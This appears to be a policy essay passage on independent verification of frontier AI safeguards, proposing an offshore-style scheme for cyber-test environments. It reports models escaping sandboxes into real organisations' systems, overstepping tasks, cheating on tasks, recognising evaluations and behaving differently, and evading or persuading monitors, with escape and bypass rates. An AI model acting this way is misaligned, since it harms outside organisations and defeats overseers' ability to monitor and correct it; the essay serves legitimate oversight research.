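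Another response, which Freedman and Hadfield argue, is that insurers need verifiers because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and IVOs would supply one. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports them. Insurers cannot see whether a client's claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price risk but could not make clients reduce it. Brundage and colleagues add that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

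The institute makes the stronger argument about incentives, but its opponents are right that an insurer still needs someone to inspect the safeguards. The two ideas are compatible because an insurer could hire a licensed IVO, which would then have a client that loses money if the report is too lenient.

Governments could also do the checking themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, also wants the government to provide assurance. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology, and worry about concentrating oversight in one institution. But private expertise is scarce too. They estimate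 that only a few hundred people worldwide, including government staff, assess the safety of frontier models full-time.

### What developers must do now

Few of these proposals had become law by December 2026. The main exception is Illinois's SB 315, signed in July. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

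Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot program. The Institute for Law & AI says that the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered certified developers a shield from liability.

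None of the federal bills has passed. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally joining her. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill keeps IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards. Those standards were much of what was meant to distinguish an IVO from an auditor who checks whether a company keeps its own promises. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs and would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

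The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) focuses on building a profession of AI assurers, with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills they need and an £11 million innovation fund. It covers all kinds of AI and does not require frontier developers to hire assurers.

Developers' own promises leave them considerable discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to have outsiders stress-test its safeguards if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and "if high quality third-party testing is available". The paper concludes that this testing appears optional. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI made a firmer commitment to independent evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this too depends on finding qualified assessors. They also found that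 outside assessors mostly measured what models could do and seldom tested whether safeguards were strong enough against a clearly defined threat.

Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports no penalty for missing the date. The companies are due to hire the auditors before their January deadline for settling control standards.

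## Would an offshore-style verification scheme work for AI safeguards?

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They usually ask it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The model runs without the filters that normally block such requests, so that developers can measure its full ability. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

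That protection failed in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, when its models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that the test environment had an open path to the internet, and Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The break-ins happened in six of 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

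An offshore-style scheme might have revealed the open path sooner. The scheme below is a hypothetical adaptation of the offshore steps, with illustrative figures. No regulator or company has proposed it.

### A scheme for a test environment

Two companies that share a job can easily misunderstand each other, as Anthropic and its contractor did about internet access, so the scheme needs a duty holder. Here that is the developer, because it decides to run a model without the usual filters, and it is responsible for the contractor's environment as well as its own.

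In this scheme, a major accident occurs when a model under test enters a real computer system without permission and causes serious harm or could easily have done so. The threshold is debatable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that one influential framework for AI safety cases counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. None of Anthropic's incidents came near that scale, so the scheme follows offshore law and also counts events with the potential for serious harm.

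The developer then lists its critical elements and writes a performance standard for each. Most entries in the table adapt practices that Anthropic introduced after the incidents and described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Critical element | Performance standard | Developer's check | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | No machine in the exercise can connect to anything outside except the model's own interface | Automated connection test before every run | Its own connection tests, from machines it chooses |
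| Sandbox, the software that confines the model | A model told to escape fails in 200 supervised attempts | Repeats the attempts with each new model | Witnesses some attempts and judges whether they were hard enough |
| Live monitor | Blocks 99% of staged escape attempts before they take effect | Stages attempts every week | Stages attempts the developer has not seen |
| Design of the exercise | A solution exists inside the exercise, and the instructions say what is off limits | Solves each exercise before use | Tries a sample of exercises |

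The last row is included because a badly designed exercise can contribute to an accident. When a model cannot complete a task as intended, it often tries another way. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking test. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

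Suppose the developer's automated test tries to reach the internet from the machine where the model starts, and is blocked every time, as it should be. The verifier's engineer sees in the network plan that the model is supposed to break into a second machine, so she repeats the test from there and reaches the internet. The developer's records were accurate, but it had run the test from the wrong machine. The technicians offshore made a similar mistake when they timed a valve they had just loosened.

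After the verifier reports the failure, the developer stops all runs in that environment, closes the path and tests again from every machine. It then searches the records of earlier runs for any model that used the path, and warns anyone affected. It also rewrites the automated test and applies the new version to its other environments. The verifier repeats its own check before the runs resume.

Anthropic did much of this without a verifier. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records, identified three incidents the next day, and began notifying the affected organisations three days later. It then added a live monitor and asked outside testers to commit to its new practices. AISI also had an incident in July and paused its riskiest tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing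 about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate its incidents after the fact, but a verifier would do its main work before an accident happens.

### What a verifier would have caught

A verifier that tested the connections itself would probably have found Anthropic's open path, which was a simple configuration mistake. The incidents began in January, so even quarterly checks might have prevented the later ones.

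A verifier that relied on records would have done much worse. Reading 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have given it about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six in which models broke into real systems. The instructions to the models stated that there was no internet access. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for assurance that only confirms claims already made in the documents.

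The environment might also have been missing from the list. Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones, and that an exercise with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. A verifier could have recorded a reservation about the omission, but only if it had started from the possible accident and asked what a capable model could reach. Offshore verifiers have not always done the equivalent.

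Two other incidents show the limits of checking isolation. OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw, so a configuration check would not have caught it. In AISI's incident, internet access was deliberate, so protecting outsiders depended on the model's own restraint and on live monitoring, which AISI added only after the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

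### Listing the critical elements

An offshore verifier works from a list of equipment. Whether anyone can write such a list for AI depends on where the danger lies.

A verification scheme could concentrate on the controls around a model. A verifier can test a filter or a network boundary without understanding everything that happens inside the model. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces work on "guardrails", a popular term for such controls that it suggests may be too simple. The work draws on safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk, especially from general-purpose AI. AISI (2026) takes a similar view of test environments, which it says must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

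However, some of the hazard lies in the model's own behaviour, so the same flaw in the same environment is much more dangerous with one model than with another. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. In Anthropic's own simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

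Under offshore law, a model could go on the list for the same reason as a gas pipe, because its failure could cause an accident. But engineers have no measurement for a model comparable to the thickness of a pipe wall. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious, and its investigators could not find a single root cause afterwards. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) favours arguing for the safety of the whole system, including its context, which would at least cover the model and its controls in one argument.

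The best reply is to list the model as a safety-critical element, assume it will misbehave, and require the other elements to work even if it does. This is reasonable for a test environment, which a developer can usually seal. It is harder for an assistant that needs access to a customer's email and bank account, because safety then depends on noticing misbehaviour in time. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

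Developers also have to know which accidents to plan for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds it unclear which hazardous events an AI safety case should cover, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses how to identify events and controls. Anthropic had never run a test exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, but it now does. Offshore regulators also learned from accidents, but oil companies already knew about basic hazards such as gas fires.

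### Standards when attackers adapt

A performance standard for a valve can last for years. A standard for a model's filter would probably need updating more often, because people who want to misuse the model look for ways round the filter and share what they find.

One solution is to state the standard as the effort an attacker needs, much as fire walls are rated by how long they hold back a fire. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A standard might require that three experts with the best public AI tools need at least 100 hours to find one.

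Unlike with a fire wall, once someone gets past the filter, the next attacker can copy the method in minutes. The filter therefore also needs a standard for how quickly the developer detects and closes a known bypass. The standard would also need an expiry date, because a filter that withstands 100 hours of attack today may withstand only ten next year as attackers get better tools.

Failure rates are even harder to verify. If a monitor catches 300 staged escape attempts out of 300, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching them all. This calculation holds only if real attempts resemble the staged ones. An attacker has a strong incentive to try something different, and a model that persists at its task may well do so too.

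In some industries, engineers assign a safety function an "integrity level", which sets how much the function must reduce risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that an AI equivalent could be useful, but acknowledges long-standing reservations about these levels. It also predicts that many quantitative methods will work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier models.

The Next Web (2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists disagree even on whether test environments should have controlled internet access, because a sealed environment gives a less realistic measure of what a model could do in an attack. Anthropic's practices allow tests with controlled internet access, and it will work with outside evaluators on these tests to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The verifier would then have to hold the live monitor to a much higher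 standard, since containment would depend on the monitor instead of isolation.

Offshore duty holders also write their own standards, so an AI scheme could begin before the industry agrees on numerical thresholds. But offshore companies can draw on decades of engineering codes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* counts the lack of an equivalent among the most significant obstacles to AI safety cases, because developers have no shared obligations to derive specific requirements from. AISI did not publish its view of the technical practices developers most urgently need until October 2026. Until such practices are established, a verifier can report that a filter meets the developer's standard but will have little to cite if it thinks that standard is too low.

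### Tests that a model may recognise

The valve passed its timed test because technicians had loosened it first, which would not happen in an emergency. An AI model may behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

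A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more worrying figure from Anthropic, which used tools that read a model's internal state and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

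*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task where models were known to cheat. Adding a line that said the task measured their behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers one task. If it holds more widely, a verifier whose test is obvious to the model could underestimate a problem about fivefold.

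Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real systems as simulated. They did this in the Anthropic incidents, where Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real. A verifier should still count such behaviour against the model, while giving good behaviour in a test less weight than before.

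Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

Test recognition is much less of a problem for checks on equipment. Whether a network connection is open doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test, and the verifier can check the connection without running the model. Verifiers can also search the records of past test runs for harm, which is how Anthropic found its incidents. To check the model itself, they would need access to its internal workings, and the methods for reading those are immature. In the Mythos 5 case, these methods gave only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

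### Keeping up with changes

An offshore verifier might see a valve tested once a year. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often, and sometimes faster than their own staff can check. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models learn from, faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. Keeping up is even harder for outsiders. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are straining independent evaluators.

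Outside evaluators also tend to arrive late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees, and is preparing to take on that role itself.

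*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by safety engineers, makes the related complaint that AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe draws on decisions its makers took throughout its design, and testing is only one part of it. The offshore scheme is better here because the verifier must comment on the critical elements before the design is complete. The scheme's test of independence would also constrain Apollo's idea, since an embedded evaluator who helped to design a safeguard could not later verify it.

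Offshore verification handles frequent change by dividing the work. For AI, the developer's automated checks would run before every test, and the verifier would check that the automation works. The verifier could also review warnings that staff had overruled. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

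The developer would return to the verifier only for a material change, as offshore duty holders do. Rewording an exercise might not count, but altering the network would. A new model should always count, even if every safeguard stays the same. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the most complex escapes, but a monitor that had passed with the older models could still fail with this one.

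The verifier would therefore have to test the monitor against each new model before the hacking tests began, when nobody yet knew what the model could do. Anthropic's practices suggest a fairly safe way to do this. Under close supervision, testers ask the model to escape from a sandbox that has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it gets out of the first sandbox.
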